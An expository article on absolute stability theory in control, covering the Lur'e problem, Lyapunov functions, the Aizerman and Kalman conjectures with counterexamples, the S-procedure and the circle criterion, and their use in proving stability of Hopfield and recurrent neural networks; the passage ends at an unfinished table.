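# Absolute stability theory and the early stability analysis of Hopfield and recurrent neural networks

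## The Lur'e problem and what absolute stability means

Absolute stability theory is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves by feedback. It studies a feedback loop between a linear dynamical system whose equations are known and a nonlinear element whose input–output curve is known only to stay within certain bounds. The question is whether the loop comes to rest from every starting point, for every curve within those bounds. Anatolii Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov posed this question in the Soviet Union in 1944, and Fradkov (2020), in *Early ideas of the absolute stability theory*, calls the resulting theory historically the first systematic part of automatic control theory. In the 1990s researchers used its tools to prove that certain neural networks settle to a single resting state, and since about 2019 others have used them to verify trained networks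 by computer. The tools apply because a network whose neurons act on one another in loops obeys the same equations as the original control problem, with many curves instead of one.

### The problem of 1944

*The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev et al., 2021) traces the problem to the Watt governor, which held the speed of a steam engine steady. In 1868 about 75,000 engines in England alone had one, but many ran unsteadily and accidents were common. In 1877 the Petersburg professor I. A. Vyshnegradsky wrote equations for the engine and governor, left out dry friction to make them linear, and found the conditions under which they were stable. He conjectured that the same conditions would keep the real machine steady from any initial state. In 1885 H. Léauté showed that governors with dry friction could keep oscillating. A. A. Andronov and A. G. Maier later proved Vyshnegradsky's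 conjecture for his own model, but their proof covered only one machine with one friction law.

Lur'e and Postnikov studied a whole family of nonlinearities at once. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) describes the practical concern as the actuator, the valve or motor that carries out the controller's command. A designer can choose a linear feedback law that works well in theory, but the actuator does not deliver it exactly. Friction resists its motion, small commands may fall into a dead zone and have no effect, and a valve can only open so far. The actuator's characteristics also drift in service in ways the designer cannot know beforehand.

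The idea of describing such a curve only by an angle that contains it predates the 1944 paper. In his 2002 survey, *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems*, Liberzon credits it to B. V. Bulgakov, who in 1942 was studying the conditions under which a controlled system has no self-sustained oscillations. Lur'e and Postnikov used Bulgakov's angle to study stability instead. Liberzon estimates that some 1,500 papers, surveys and monographs had followed by 2002.

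They used the method that Aleksandr Lyapunov had introduced in the 1890s. In the introduction to his 1951 book, Lur'e wrote that Lyapunov's ideas had until recently seemed to have little practical use but would soon help to solve "the urgent problems of contemporary engineering" (quoted in Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, 1994). The calculations were by hand, which in practice limited the method to systems of second or third order.

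### Rest, return and Lyapunov functions

The state of a system is a vector x, such as the positions and speeds of its parts, and a differential equation ẋ = f(x) gives its rate of change. An *equilibrium* is a state x̄ with f(x̄) = 0, so a system placed there stays there. For example, the equation ẋ = −x + 3 has its equilibrium at x̄ = 3. Measuring the state from that point, with z = x − 3, turns the equation into ż = −z and puts the equilibrium at the origin. The same change of variable works for any equilibrium, so most theorems are stated only for the origin.

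An equilibrium is *globally asymptotically stable* if trajectories that start close to it stay close and every trajectory converges to it, wherever it starts. The origin has this property for ẋ = −x. It does not for ẋ = −x + x³, where the trajectory from x = 0.5 converges to zero but the one from x = 2 goes to infinity. Both conditions in the definition are necessary. Narendra and Taylor (1973), in *Frequency Domain Criteria for Absolute Stability*, cite a second-order system, due to Vinograd, whose origin attracts trajectories but is unstable because some that start arbitrarily close to it make a large excursion before converging.

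Lyapunov's method can establish stability without solving the differential equation, which is usually impossible. A *Lyapunov function* V(x) is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. For ẋ = −x, V = x² works, since V̇ = 2xẋ = −2x². To conclude that stability is global, one also needs V to grow without limit as the state moves away in any direction, a condition E. A. Barbashin and N. N. Krasovsky supplied in 1952. Their counterexample, which Kuznetsov and colleagues reproduce, uses V = x₂² + x₁²/(1 + x₁²). For a suitable system, this function decreases along every trajectory, yet some trajectories never reach the origin. The curves V = c close around the origin only for c < 1. For larger c they extend to infinity along the x₁ direction, so a trajectory can move outward while V decreases.

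For a linear system ẋ = Ax, finding a Lyapunov function is an algebraic problem. The candidate is V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Then V̇ = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so P must be positive definite (xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x) and AᵀP + PA must be negative definite. Lyapunov proved that such a P exists exactly when the system is stable, that is, when A is *Hurwitz* (all its eigenvalues have negative real parts).

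This pair of conditions is the oldest example of a *linear matrix inequality*, or LMI, which requires a symmetric matrix depending linearly on unknown numbers to be positive or negative definite. Take the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ and try V = x₁² + px₂². The matrix AᵀP + PA has −2 and −2p on its diagonal and 4 off it, so it is negative definite exactly when 4p > 16. This rules out p = 1 but allows p = 5. A *semidefinite program*, or SDP, is an optimization problem with a linear objective and constraints of this kind. An example is to find the smallest p for which the matrix above has no positive eigenvalue, which is p = 4. Lur'e and Postnikov did not write matrix inequalities, but Boyd and colleagues observe that their stability conditions have that form. In 1982 Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii turned the Lur'e problem with several nonlinearities into a convex optimization problem and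 solved it with an algorithm guaranteed to find a Lyapunov function of the chosen form if one existed. Researchers developed fast interior-point methods for such problems from 1988 onward.

### The loop, its signs and its bounds

The system that Lur'e and Postnikov studied has the form

ẋ = Ax + Bφ(y), y = Cx.

Here y is the input to the nonlinear element, φ(y) is its output, and the matrices A, B and C describe the linear part. The nonlinear element is *static*, meaning that its output at any moment depends only on its input at that moment. Engineers now call this a *Lur'e system*. The name is transliterated from Russian and also appears as Lurie, Lurye and Luré.

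Many of the classical results concern the *transfer function* of the linear part, which records how it responds to oscillations of each frequency. In the notation used here it is

G(s) = −C(sI − A)⁻¹B.

Setting s = jω in G(s), where j is the imaginary unit, gives the response at frequency ω. For ẋ = −x − φ(y), y = x, the formula gives G(s) = 1/(s + 1). This G leaves a slow oscillation nearly unchanged, but at ω = 1 it reduces the amplitude to about 71% and adds a lag of 45 degrees. The minus sign in the definition of G gives the loop negative feedback, y = −Gφ(y), as in the classical theorems. Kellett, like Narendra and Taylor, puts the minus sign in the differential equation, ẋ = Ax − Bφ(y), and defines G without it. Replacing B with −B converts one convention into the other.

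What remains is to say what one knows about φ. A *sector bound* confines the graph between two lines through the origin. In the most common case, the sector [0, k], the ratio φ(y)/y lies between 0 and k for every y ≠ 0, and φ(0) = 0. A valve that ignores commands smaller than some threshold and beyond it follows them with slope one lies in the sector [0, 1]. So does a valve that follows small commands exactly and then saturates. The two behave quite differently, one failing at small signals and the other at large ones, and the sector bound treats them alike. It can also take the form of a single inequality,

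φ(y)(ky − φ(y)) ≥ 0,

which is quadratic in the pair y and φ(y). Most of the later theory works with the bound in this shape, because quadratic inequalities combine easily with quadratic Lyapunov functions.

A *slope restriction* is stronger than a sector condition because it bounds the slope of every chord of the graph, (φ(a) − φ(b))/(a − b), including chords that don't start at the origin. If φ(0) = 0, setting b = 0 shows that slopes in [0, k] imply the sector [0, k]. The converse is false, since the function y·sin²(y) stays in the sector [0, 1] but has unbounded slopes.

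The usual activation functions of neural networks, which convert a neuron's input into its output, satisfy both kinds of bound. *Analysis of Lurie Systems for Learning and Control* (Richardson, 2026) lists bounds for several of them, and the table gives the three that matter most here.

| Activation function | Formula | Sector | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, y) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh(y) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
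| Shifted logistic | 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) − 1/2 | [0, 1/4] | [0, 1/4] |

The logistic function needs the shift because φ(0) = 1/2 without it, and a curve must pass through the origin to lie in a sector. Richardson gives the sector of the shifted function as [0, 1], which is correct but loose, because its steepest slope is 1/4 and no chord from the origin can be steeper than that. A stability test that uses k = 1 instead of k = 1/4 can reject connections as weak as a quarter of the strength that the tighter bound would allow.

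### The quantifier

In Liberzon's formulation, the absolute stability problem is to find conditions, given A, B, C and a number k > 0, under which the equilibrium x = 0 of ẋ = Ax + Bφ(y), y = Cx, is globally asymptotically stable *for every* function φ in the sector [0, k] that is regular enough for the differential equation to have a unique solution. A system with this property is *absolutely stable* with respect to that class of functions.

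Absolute stability requires the loop to be stable for every φ within the bounds. Simulating the loop with φ = tanh from a thousand starting points tests one function, and only at those points. A proof must cover the dead zone, the saturating valve, the straight line φ(y) = ky and every irregular curve between the bounds, so it can use the bounds on φ but not its formula. Narendra and Taylor consider the lasting idea of the 1944 paper to be that the conditions apply to the linear part, which the engineer knows and can redesign, and guarantee stability for any nonlinearity in the class.

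In one dimension the whole problem fits in a few lines. Let ẋ = −x + bφ(x) with φ in the sector [0, k], and take V = x². Then

V̇ = −2x² + 2bxφ(x) = −2x²(1 − b·φ(x)/x).

If b is zero or negative, the bracket is at least 1 and V decreases for every φ in the sector. If b is positive, the worst case is φ(x)/x = k, so V decreases for every φ in the sector as long as bk < 1. This condition is also necessary, because the class includes the linear function φ(x) = kx, which gives ẋ = (bk − 1)x, and nonzero solutions of this equation do not return to zero when bk ≥ 1. The system is therefore absolutely stable if and only if bk < 1. With b = 2, the class containing the shifted logistic function satisfies the condition, since bk = 1/2, but the class containing tanh does not. Stability also fails for tanh itself, because ẋ = −x + 2tanh(x) has two nonzero equilibria, near x = ±1.92.

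The one-dimensional argument also gives a necessary condition in any dimension. The class contains every linear function φ(y) = hy with h between 0 and k, and each one turns the loop into the linear system ẋ = (A + hBC)x. Absolute stability therefore requires all of these systems to be stable. In particular, A must be Hurwitz, since h = 0 is allowed. Kellett remarks that the designer may already have ensured this with linear feedback.

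Different authors have placed different restrictions on φ. In the 1944 problem, as Narendra and Taylor report it, the graph of φ only had to lie in the first and third quadrants, which is a sector with no upper limit. Adding an upper limit or a slope restriction shrinks the class of allowed nonlinearities, so more linear systems qualify as absolutely stable. According to the encyclopedia article *Absolute stability* (2021), the slope-restricted case has drawn particular attention.

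Absolute stability is also distinct from the existence of a convenient type of Lyapunov function that proves it. Kalman separated the two questions in *Lyapunov Functions for the Problem of Lur'e in Automatic Control* (1963). He first asked when the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable for every φ in a class. He then reserved the name "Problem of Lur'e" for a narrower, essentially algebraic question: when does a Lyapunov function consisting of a quadratic form plus the integral of φ, the type Lur'e and Postnikov had introduced, prove stability for the entire class? A complete answer to this narrower question can still leave some absolutely stable systems without a proof. In practice, an absolute stability criterion is a sufficient condition, as *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability* (2024) puts it. The gap between the systems a criterion certifies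 and those that are actually absolutely stable is called *conservatism*.

### The Hopfield network as a Lur'e system

In 1984 John Hopfield published *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, and in it Hopfield (1984) described a network of model neurons with a smooth, S-shaped response. In the notation used here its equations are

ẋ = −Dx + Wφ(x) + u.

The component xᵢ is the internal activity of neuron i. Without input, it decays at rate dᵢ > 0, and D is the diagonal matrix of these rates. The function φ acts on each neuron separately. The entry wᵢⱼ of the weight matrix W is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and u is a constant external input. Older papers write T for W and call it the interconnection matrix.

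This is nearly a Lur'e system already, except that the input u moves the equilibrium away from the origin. Suppose that x̄ is an equilibrium, so that −Dx̄ + Wφ(x̄) + u = 0. Put z = x − x̄ and subtract this equation from the network's own. The input cancels, and what is left is

ż = −Dz + Wψ(z), where ψ(z) = φ(z + x̄) − φ(x̄).

This is a Lur'e system with A = −D, B = W and C = I, and its transfer function is G(s) = −(sI + D)⁻¹W. There is now one nonlinearity per neuron, each acting on its own component of z.

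This shift changes the nonlinearity, so a sector bound on φ is no longer enough. Such a bound limits the slopes of chords from the origin but in general implies nothing about chords from another point of the graph. A slope restriction limits all chords, so if the slopes of φ lie in [0, k], then ψ lies in the sector [0, k] for every x̄. For example, take a single neuron with ẋ = −x − tanh(x) + u and choose u ≈ 1.76, which places the equilibrium at x̄ = 1. The shifted function is tanh(z + 1) − tanh(1). Its slope at the origin is only 0.42, and as z becomes more negative, its ratio to z rises to about 0.82 and then falls. The ratio still lies between 0 and 1 because the slopes of tanh do.

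Changing the constant input u changes x̄ and ψ, but the new ψ belongs to the same sector, so a proof that covers the sector covers every u for which an equilibrium exists. This is why definitions of absolute stability for neural networks usually include the phrase "for every constant input". The existence of an equilibrium still has to be checked. When φ is bounded, as tanh is, at least one equilibrium always exists. An equilibrium solves x = D⁻¹(Wφ(x) + u), and because the right-hand side is continuous and stays in a bounded box, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. When φ is unbounded, as ReLU is, there may be no equilibrium. For example, the single neuron ẋ = −x + 2max(0, x) + 1 has ẋ > 0 for every x.

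Global asymptotic stability also rules out a second equilibrium. It therefore suits a network that should compute one answer from its input regardless of its initial state, but not one meant to store several memories as equilibria, the use for which Hopfield devised an energy function. Richardson treats recurrent networks in general as Lur'e systems, and a feedforward network controlling a linear plant also has this form.

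Absolute stability theory was built for systems with one uncertain component, such as a valve, but it also applies to networks of many neurons with known activation functions. Its proofs use only the inequalities that a component's curve satisfies, and tanh satisfies them too. A network of n neurons requires n such inequalities instead of one. Because the proofs use nothing about tanh beyond its bounds, a network that settles with tanh can fail the test because some other curve in the class would keep it from settling.

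## Why testing linear gains is not enough: the Aizerman and Kalman conjectures

A loop that is absolutely stable in the sector [0, k] must be stable for every constant gain h in that range, and in one dimension the converse holds. In 1949 the Soviet control theorist M. A. Aizerman asked whether the converse holds in general. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, Aizerman had learned at Andronov's seminar in Moscow of Andronov and Maier's proof for the Watt governor.

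*Aizerman's conjecture* is that if the loop is stable for every constant gain in a sector, it is globally asymptotically stable for every nonlinearity in that sector. As Liberzon notes, a proof would have reduced the whole theory to the stability of linear systems. Linear stability is routine to check with the Routh–Hurwitz test, which uses a short list of inequalities in the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial and doesn't require computing eigenvalues.

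### Why the conjecture looked right

At each moment, the nonlinear loop coincides with the linear loop of gain h = φ(y)/y, which is stable by hypothesis. The *describing function method*, a standard engineering approximation, also suggests that the nonlinear loop is stable. It assumes that any oscillation is nearly sinusoidal, y ≈ a·cos ωt, and replaces φ with the constant gain that best reproduces its effect on that sinusoid. This gain is a weighted average of φ(y)/y over one period, so it lies in the sector. A sustained oscillation would require a linear loop that neither grows nor decays at that gain, but all the linear loops in the sector are stable. Kuznetsov (2015), in *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models*, says that people proposed the conjecture because it agreed with such simplified methods.

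Both arguments have gaps. The describing function method leaves out the higher harmonics that φ generates. The argument from instantaneous gains does not account for the gain changing as the system moves, and switching between stable systems can produce an unstable one. For example, the lightly damped oscillator ẍ + 0.1ẋ + hx = 0 is stable for every constant h > 0, but it becomes unstable if h is 4 whenever x is returning to zero and 1 whenever x is moving away. A mass released from rest at x = 1 passes through zero at a speed of nearly 2, and the weaker spring then lets it travel to about x = −1.8 before it turns. The amplitude grows by a factor of about 1.8 with each half-swing.

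A static nonlinearity cannot do this to the oscillator, because φ(x)/x has the same value at a given x whichever way the mass is moving. The energy V = ẋ²/2 + ∫φ(x)dx never increases, since V̇ = −0.1ẋ². But in a larger loop, y is only one of several signals, and the gain may rise and fall at the times needed to sustain an oscillation.

### How Aizerman's conjecture failed

In 1952 N. N. Krasovsky published a second-order counterexample with solutions that go to infinity. One can check a system that fails in this way by hand:

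ẋ₁ = x₂ − φ(x₁), ẋ₂ = −φ(x₁).

With φ(y) = hy, the characteristic polynomial is λ² + hλ + h, so the loop is stable for every h > 0. Now suppose φ(y) = y/(1 + y²)², for which φ(y)/y is positive and at most 1. This function never exceeds 0.33, and the area under its graph from zero to infinity is 1/2. Consider the trajectory that starts at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2. As long as x₂ stays above 1.5, x₁ increases at a rate of at least 1.1, so x₂ can fall by at most 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.45. Therefore x₂ never reaches 1.5, and x₁ grows without bound.

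A Lur'e–Postnikov function, a quadratic form plus the integral of φ, nearly meets the conditions for global stability here. For V = x₂²/2 + ∫φ, with the integral running from 0 to x₁, V̇ = −φ(x₁)². But the integral never exceeds 1/2, so V does not grow without limit as x₁ increases, and Barbashin and Krasovsky's condition fails.

The example works only because φ(y)/y approaches zero far from the origin and the linear loop is not stable at h = 0. If φ(y)/y stayed above some positive number, the integral would be unbounded and V would prove global stability. Liberzon's version of the conjecture also requires stability at the end gains, which rules the example out. That probably explains why he credits the negative answer to V. A. Pliss, who constructed a third-order counterexample in 1956 and published it in 1958. Pliss had an analytical method for finding periodic oscillations in third-order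 systems that satisfy the linear conditions. In *On problems of Aizerman and Kalman* (2010), Leonov, Kuznetsov and Bragin recognized it as a special version of the describing function method for a critical case in which the ordinary method does not apply.

### Kalman's stronger hypothesis

In 1957 Rudolf Kalman independently proposed a weaker conjecture. He required the slope φ′(y), not just the ratio φ(y)/y, to stay within the range of stable gains. If it does, Kalman wrote, "it is intuitively clear that the system must be monostable", meaning that every trajectory converges to a single equilibrium. *Kalman's conjecture* covers fewer nonlinearities than Aizerman's, so it could be true even though Aizerman's is false. It excludes the φ of the second-order example, whose slope is negative for large y. Any increasing φ makes that loop stable, because the integral of φ then grows without limit.

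The slope condition also makes the conjecture more persuasive. Linearizing the loop at a state x gives the matrix A + φ′(y)BC, so Kalman's hypothesis makes the linearization stable at every state, including those far from equilibrium. This is also the natural condition to check for a network with tanh neurons.

Liberzon reports that people long assumed Kalman's conjecture to be true without a proof. In 1966 R. E. Fitts simulated fourth-order loops with the cubic nonlinearity φ(y) = y³ and observed periodic solutions. N. E. Barabanov later found mistakes in Fitts's work, constructed other fourth-order counterexamples, and proved that the conjecture holds up to order three. To build his counterexamples, he started with the discontinuous switch sign(y) and replaced it with a nearby smooth function. J. Bernat and J. Llibre objected in 1996 that an orbit may disappear during this smoothing, and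 built their counterexamples from a saturation function instead. In *Hidden oscillations*, Kuznetsov and Leonov conclude that some of Fitts's examples were false and others correct. They also give a fourth-order counterexample in which φ is tanh.

### A stable equilibrium beside three oscillations

Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2019), in *Coexistence of hidden attractors and multistability in counterexamples to the Kalman conjecture*, combined Fitts's linear system with a steep tanh. Their state consists of a variable x₁ and its first three derivatives x₂, x₃ and x₄. With the coefficients rounded, the equation is

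ẋ₄ = −0.982x₁ − 0.121x₂ − 2.025x₃ − 0.12x₄ + φ(y), y = −x₃, φ(y) = tanh(100y).

The linear part has two lightly damped resonances, at frequencies of 0.9 and 1.1. Replacing φ(y) with hy changes only the coefficient of x₃, and the characteristic polynomial becomes λ⁴ + 0.12λ³ + (2.025 + h)λ² + 0.121λ + 0.982. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is stable for every h above −0.043. The slopes of φ lie between 0 and 100, so every linearization is stable. The origin is the only equilibrium, and all trajectories that start close enough converge to it.

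Yet in simulations, trajectories from three other starting points settle into three different periodic orbits. The starting points are (−2.114, 0.664, 0.892, 0.279), (0.625, 3.732, 0, −3.473), and the second point with all signs reversed. In the 2019 study, trajectories started from a grid of points around each orbit also all converged to that orbit, which is numerical evidence that small disturbances do not destroy these oscillations. The describing function method, however, predicts no oscillation in this loop, because an oscillation would require a gain of −0.043 and tanh has only positive gains.

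In *discrete time*, where the state moves in steps, Kalman's conjecture fails even at second order, as W. P. Heath, J. Carrasco and M. de la Sen showed in 2015. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020) lists several systems for which it fails. One of them obeys

yₙ₊₁ = 1.8yₙ − 0.81yₙ₋₁ − 0.1φ(yₙ)

and is stable for every constant gain from 0 up to 36.1. For this system one can construct an exact counterexample by hand. Let φ(y) = 29.9y for y ≤ 1.9 and φ(y) = 24.2y + 10.83 for larger y, so that its only slopes are 29.9 and 24.2. Starting from the successive values −28.1 and 31.9, the next value is 57.42 + 22.761 − 78.281 = 1.9. The two after that are −28.1 and 31.9, and the cycle repeats forever. Small initial values never reach the bend in φ, so they follow the linear loop with gain 29.9 and decay to zero. Rounding off the corner at 1.9 without moving the three points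 makes φ smooth and leaves the cycle intact.

Counterexamples are easier to build in discrete time because a periodic orbit visits only finitely many points. The function φ has to pass through those points and the origin, with the slope of every chord between them in the allowed range, and its shape elsewhere is free. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a systematic way to construct destabilizing nonlinearities. Each such nonlinearity sets an upper limit on the gains for which the loop can be absolutely stable.

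A network has many nonlinearities, and the corresponding conjecture for general systems, which Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe proposed in 1960, requires only that the linearization be stable at every state. It is true in two dimensions and false in three. Anna Cima and colleagues found a polynomial counterexample in 1997:

ẋ = −x + z(x + yz)², ẏ = −y − (x + yz)², ż = −z.

All three eigenvalues of the system's linearization equal −1 at every point. Even so, the solution x = 18eᵗ, y = −12e²ᵗ, z = e⁻ᵗ goes to infinity.

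### Why simulation can miss the oscillation

In 2009, G. A. Leonov and N. V. Kuznetsov proposed classifying oscillations by how one can find them. A *self-excited* oscillation attracts trajectories that start near an unstable equilibrium, so one can find it by simulating from such a point. A *hidden* oscillation attracts no trajectories that start near any equilibrium. The three orbits of the 2019 example are hidden, since the only equilibrium is stable and all trajectories that start near it converge to it.

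Starting simulations from random points does not reliably reveal hidden oscillations. According to Kuznetsov and Leonov's *Hidden attractors in dynamical systems*, the set of states leading to a hidden oscillation may be very small, especially in many dimensions. The numerical solver can also step over the oscillation when the gap between a stable periodic orbit and a neighboring unstable one is smaller than the solver's step. Kuznetsov gives an example with a phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronizes one oscillator with another. In a Simulink simulation, the circuit synchronized at the default accuracy setting but failed to synchronize from the same initial state when he set the relative tolerance to 10⁻³.

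Researchers find hidden oscillations by *continuation*. They start from a related system whose oscillation they can compute, gradually change it into the system of interest, and begin each simulation where the last one ended. The 2019 study started from the switch sign(y), found its periodic orbits, and moved to tanh(100y) through weighted averages of the two functions. The method can prove a loop unsafe in practice, but a failed search does not rule out an oscillation.

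To warn against inferring stability from simulations, Kuznetsov also cites the April 1992 crash of a YF-22 aircraft, which involved oscillations in a control system with saturating actuators. The pilot was part of the feedback loop, so the crash is not a clean example of Kalman's problem.

### Where the linear test is enough

Besides low-order systems, the conjecture holds for certain *positive* systems, whose states, such as concentrations or populations, stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, state the theorem for several inputs and outputs. Two matrices bound the sector, Σ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ Σ₂y. Suppose that B and C have no negative entries, that A + BΣ₁C is a *Metzler* matrix (no negative entries off the diagonal), and that A + BΣ₂C is Hurwitz. Then the loop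 is globally exponentially stable for every Φ in the sector, so only the linear loop at the top of the sector needs a stability test.

The proof is short when each nonlinearity acts on its own signal and lies in the sector [0, k]. Then Φ(y) = Hy, where H is a diagonal matrix of gains between 0 and k that changes with the state. The matrix M = A + BHC is always Metzler, and each of its entries is at most the corresponding entry of M̄ = A + kBC. Because M̄ is Metzler and stable, there is a vector v of positive weights for which every entry of vᵀM̄ is negative. Let |x| be the vector of absolute values of the entries of x, and let V = vᵀ|x| = v₁|x₁| + … + vₙ|xₙ|. Since the off-diagonal entries of M are nonnegative, V̇ ≤ vᵀM|x| ≤ vᵀM̄|x| < 0 for every nonzero x.

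Suppose two neurons follow ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2φ(x₂) and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 0.4φ(x₁), where φ lies in the sector [0, 1]. At gain 1 the eigenvalues are −1 ± √0.8, both negative, so the network settles for every such φ, as the function V = |x₁| + 2.25|x₂| proves. *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability* gives an equivalent test that uses only the response to constant signals. It requires A to be Hurwitz and the largest absolute eigenvalue of kC(−A)⁻¹B to be less than 1. Here that value is √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

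The theorem does not cover this network if any connection is inhibitory (has a negative weight), and trained networks usually have weights of both signs. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) relaxes a different assumption. Its local version of the theorem requires the sector bounds to hold only near the equilibrium, and it estimates the set of initial states from which the loop returns to that equilibrium.

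In the positive case, a single Lyapunov function V decreases for every gain in the sector, even if the gain changes over time. Testing each linear gain separately shows only that each linear loop has its own Lyapunov function. The oscillator with switching gains has no Lyapunov function common to all its gains, and proving the oscillator stable with a static φ required the integral of φ.

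## The circle criterion and the S-procedure

A single Lyapunov function that decreases for every gain in the sector proves absolute stability, since the ratio φ(y)/y always lies in the sector. The *circle criterion* determines when a quadratic function V = xᵀPx decreases in this way. Its name comes from a graphical version that engineers could check on paper. The algebraic version became more useful once computers could solve matrix inequalities.

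### From the Lyapunov function to a matrix inequality

Take the loop ẋ = Ax + Bφ(y), y = Cx, with A Hurwitz and one nonlinearity in the sector [0, k]. Along a trajectory,

V̇ = xᵀ(PA + AᵀP)x + 2xᵀPBφ(y).

The proof may not use the formula for φ, so it treats the value φ as a variable of its own beside x. V̇ is then a quadratic form in the pair (x, φ), with the matrix

```
PA + AᵀP    PB
BᵀP         0
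```

As Richardson points out, no P can make this matrix negative definite, because of the zero in its corner. The quadratic form is zero at x = 0, φ = 1, and positive if φ = 1 and x is a small multiple of PB. But V̇ has to be negative only for the pairs that the sector allows, and it excludes these. If x = 0, then y = 0 and φ(0) = 0, and a very small x cannot produce φ = 1 without a gain above k.

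The sector bound, divided by k, is φ(y − φ/k) ≥ 0. Multiplying it by 2v, where v is any nonnegative number, and adding it to V̇ gives

V̇ ≤ V̇ + 2vφ(y − φ/k).

With y = Cx, the right-hand side is a quadratic form with the matrix

```
PA + AᵀP     PB + Cᵀv
BᵀP + vC     −2v/k
```

The corner is now negative. If the whole matrix is negative definite, V̇ is negative for every nonzero x and every φ in the sector. P is then positive definite, because A is Hurwitz and PA + AᵀP is negative definite. So V is a Lyapunov function, and the loop is absolutely stable. The condition is an LMI in P and v, so a semidefinite solver can search for both at once.

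In one dimension, one can solve the LMI by hand. For ẋ = −x + bφ(x) and P = 1, the matrix has −2 and −2v/k on the diagonal and b + v off the diagonal, so it is negative definite when (b + v)² < 4v/k. For b = −5 and k = 1, the weight v = 1 fails because 16 > 4, but v = 7 succeeds because 4 < 28. In general, v = 2/k − b succeeds whenever bk < 1, which is the exact condition for absolute stability in one dimension. Multiplying v and P by the same positive number leaves the LMI true, so with a single nonlinearity one can fix v = 1 and search for P alone.

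### The S-procedure

Adding the sector inequality with a nonnegative weight is an instance of the *S-procedure*. Suppose that f and g are quadratic functions and one wants to prove that f(z) ≥ 0 wherever g(z) ≥ 0. It is enough to find a number λ ≥ 0 for which

f(z) − λg(z) ≥ 0 for every z,

because wherever g ≥ 0, this gives f ≥ λg ≥ 0. In the loop, z is the pair (x, φ), f is −V̇, g is φ(y − φ/k) and λ is 2v. The original statement concerns only some values of z, which makes it awkward to check. The combined inequality concerns all of them, so it reduces to a condition on one matrix.

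Lur'e and Postnikov used this step in 1944 without any theoretical justification, according to Derinkuyu and Pınar. Aizerman and Gantmacher named it in their 1964 book, in which S denoted an auxiliary matrix and stood for stability, according to Pólik and Terlaky's *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (2007). V. A. Yakubovich and his students in Leningrad developed the theory. In 1971 Yakubovich proved the converse, now known as the *S-lemma*: if g is positive at some point z₀, and g ≥ 0 implies f ≥ 0, then a suitable λ exists, so the S-procedure is lossless in this case.

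Yakubovich's proof is geometric. Let f and g be quadratic forms, without linear or constant terms, and plot the point (f(z), g(z)) in the plane for every z. L. L. Dines had shown that these points form a convex set, even when f and g are not convex functions. If g ≥ 0 implies f ≥ 0, the set does not meet the region where f < 0 and g ≥ 0. That region is also convex, so a line separates the two. This gives numbers a, b ≥ 0, not both zero, with af(z) − bg(z) ≥ 0 for every z. If a were zero, g could never be positive, which contradicts g(z₀) > 0. Dividing by a therefore gives f(z) − λg(z) ≥ 0 with λ = b/a. An extra variable reduces quadratic functions with linear and constant terms to this case.

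The point z₀ is necessary. Let f(z) = z and g(z) = −z². Then g ≥ 0 only at z = 0, where f is also zero, so the implication holds. But f − λg = z + λz² is negative for small negative z, whatever λ is.

The converse can also fail when there are several constraints, even if some point satisfies all of them strictly. Pólik and Terlaky give the example u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, which together imply uv ≥ 1. A proof by the S-procedure would subtract nonnegative multiples of u² − 1, v² − 1, u and v from uv − 1 and obtain a function that is never negative. Subtracting any positive multiple of u² or v² makes the result negative for large u or v. Without those multiples, uv is the only quadratic term, and it makes the result negative when u and v are large and have opposite signs.

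A loop with one nonlinearity has only one constraint, and the pair y = 1, φ = k/2 satisfies it strictly. Boyd and colleagues state the lemma for strict inequalities, which is the version needed here. The LMI therefore has a solution exactly when some function xᵀPx decreases for every pair (x, φ) in the sector. If it has no solution, proving stability requires another type of Lyapunov function or more information about φ.

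### The frequency test and the disk

In the 1960s engineers checked the criterion on the frequency response of the linear part. By the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, under mild technical conditions, the LMI has a solution exactly when

Re G(jω) > −1/k for every frequency ω.

This inequality has an interpretation in terms of energy. A system is *passive* if its stored energy never increases by more than the energy it receives, where the power received is the product of its input and output. The sector bound makes the nonlinear element passive when its input is taken as y − φ/k and its output as φ. Since y = −Gφ, the rest of the loop is the linear system G + 1/k, whose frequency response has a positive real part when the inequality holds. The linear system is then strictly passive, so it dissipates energy that the nonlinear element cannot replace.

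If the sector had no upper limit, the term 1/k would vanish and G itself would need a positive real part, so its lag would have to stay below 90 degrees. Richardson notes that many simple mechanical and electrical systems exceed that limit. A finite k allows larger lags at frequencies where the response is weak.

For a general sector [k₁, k₂], one first moves the line k₁y from the nonlinear element into the linear part. The remainder φ(y) − k₁y lies in the sector [0, k₂ − k₁], A becomes A + k₁BC, and G becomes G/(1 + k₁G). Control engineers call this a *loop transformation*. Applying the earlier test to the new loop gives

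Re [(1 + k₂G(jω)) / (1 + k₁G(jω))] > 0 for every ω.

The University of Siena lecture notes *Absolute stability* give this a geometric interpretation. If both limits are positive, the quotient has a positive real part when the lines from −1/k₁ and −1/k₂ to the point G(jω) meet at an angle of less than 90 degrees. By Thales' theorem, this happens exactly when G(jω) lies outside the circle whose diameter joins −1/k₁ and −1/k₂. The test therefore uses the *Nyquist plot*, the curve that G(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω varies.

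| Sector | Condition on the Nyquist plot |
|---|---|
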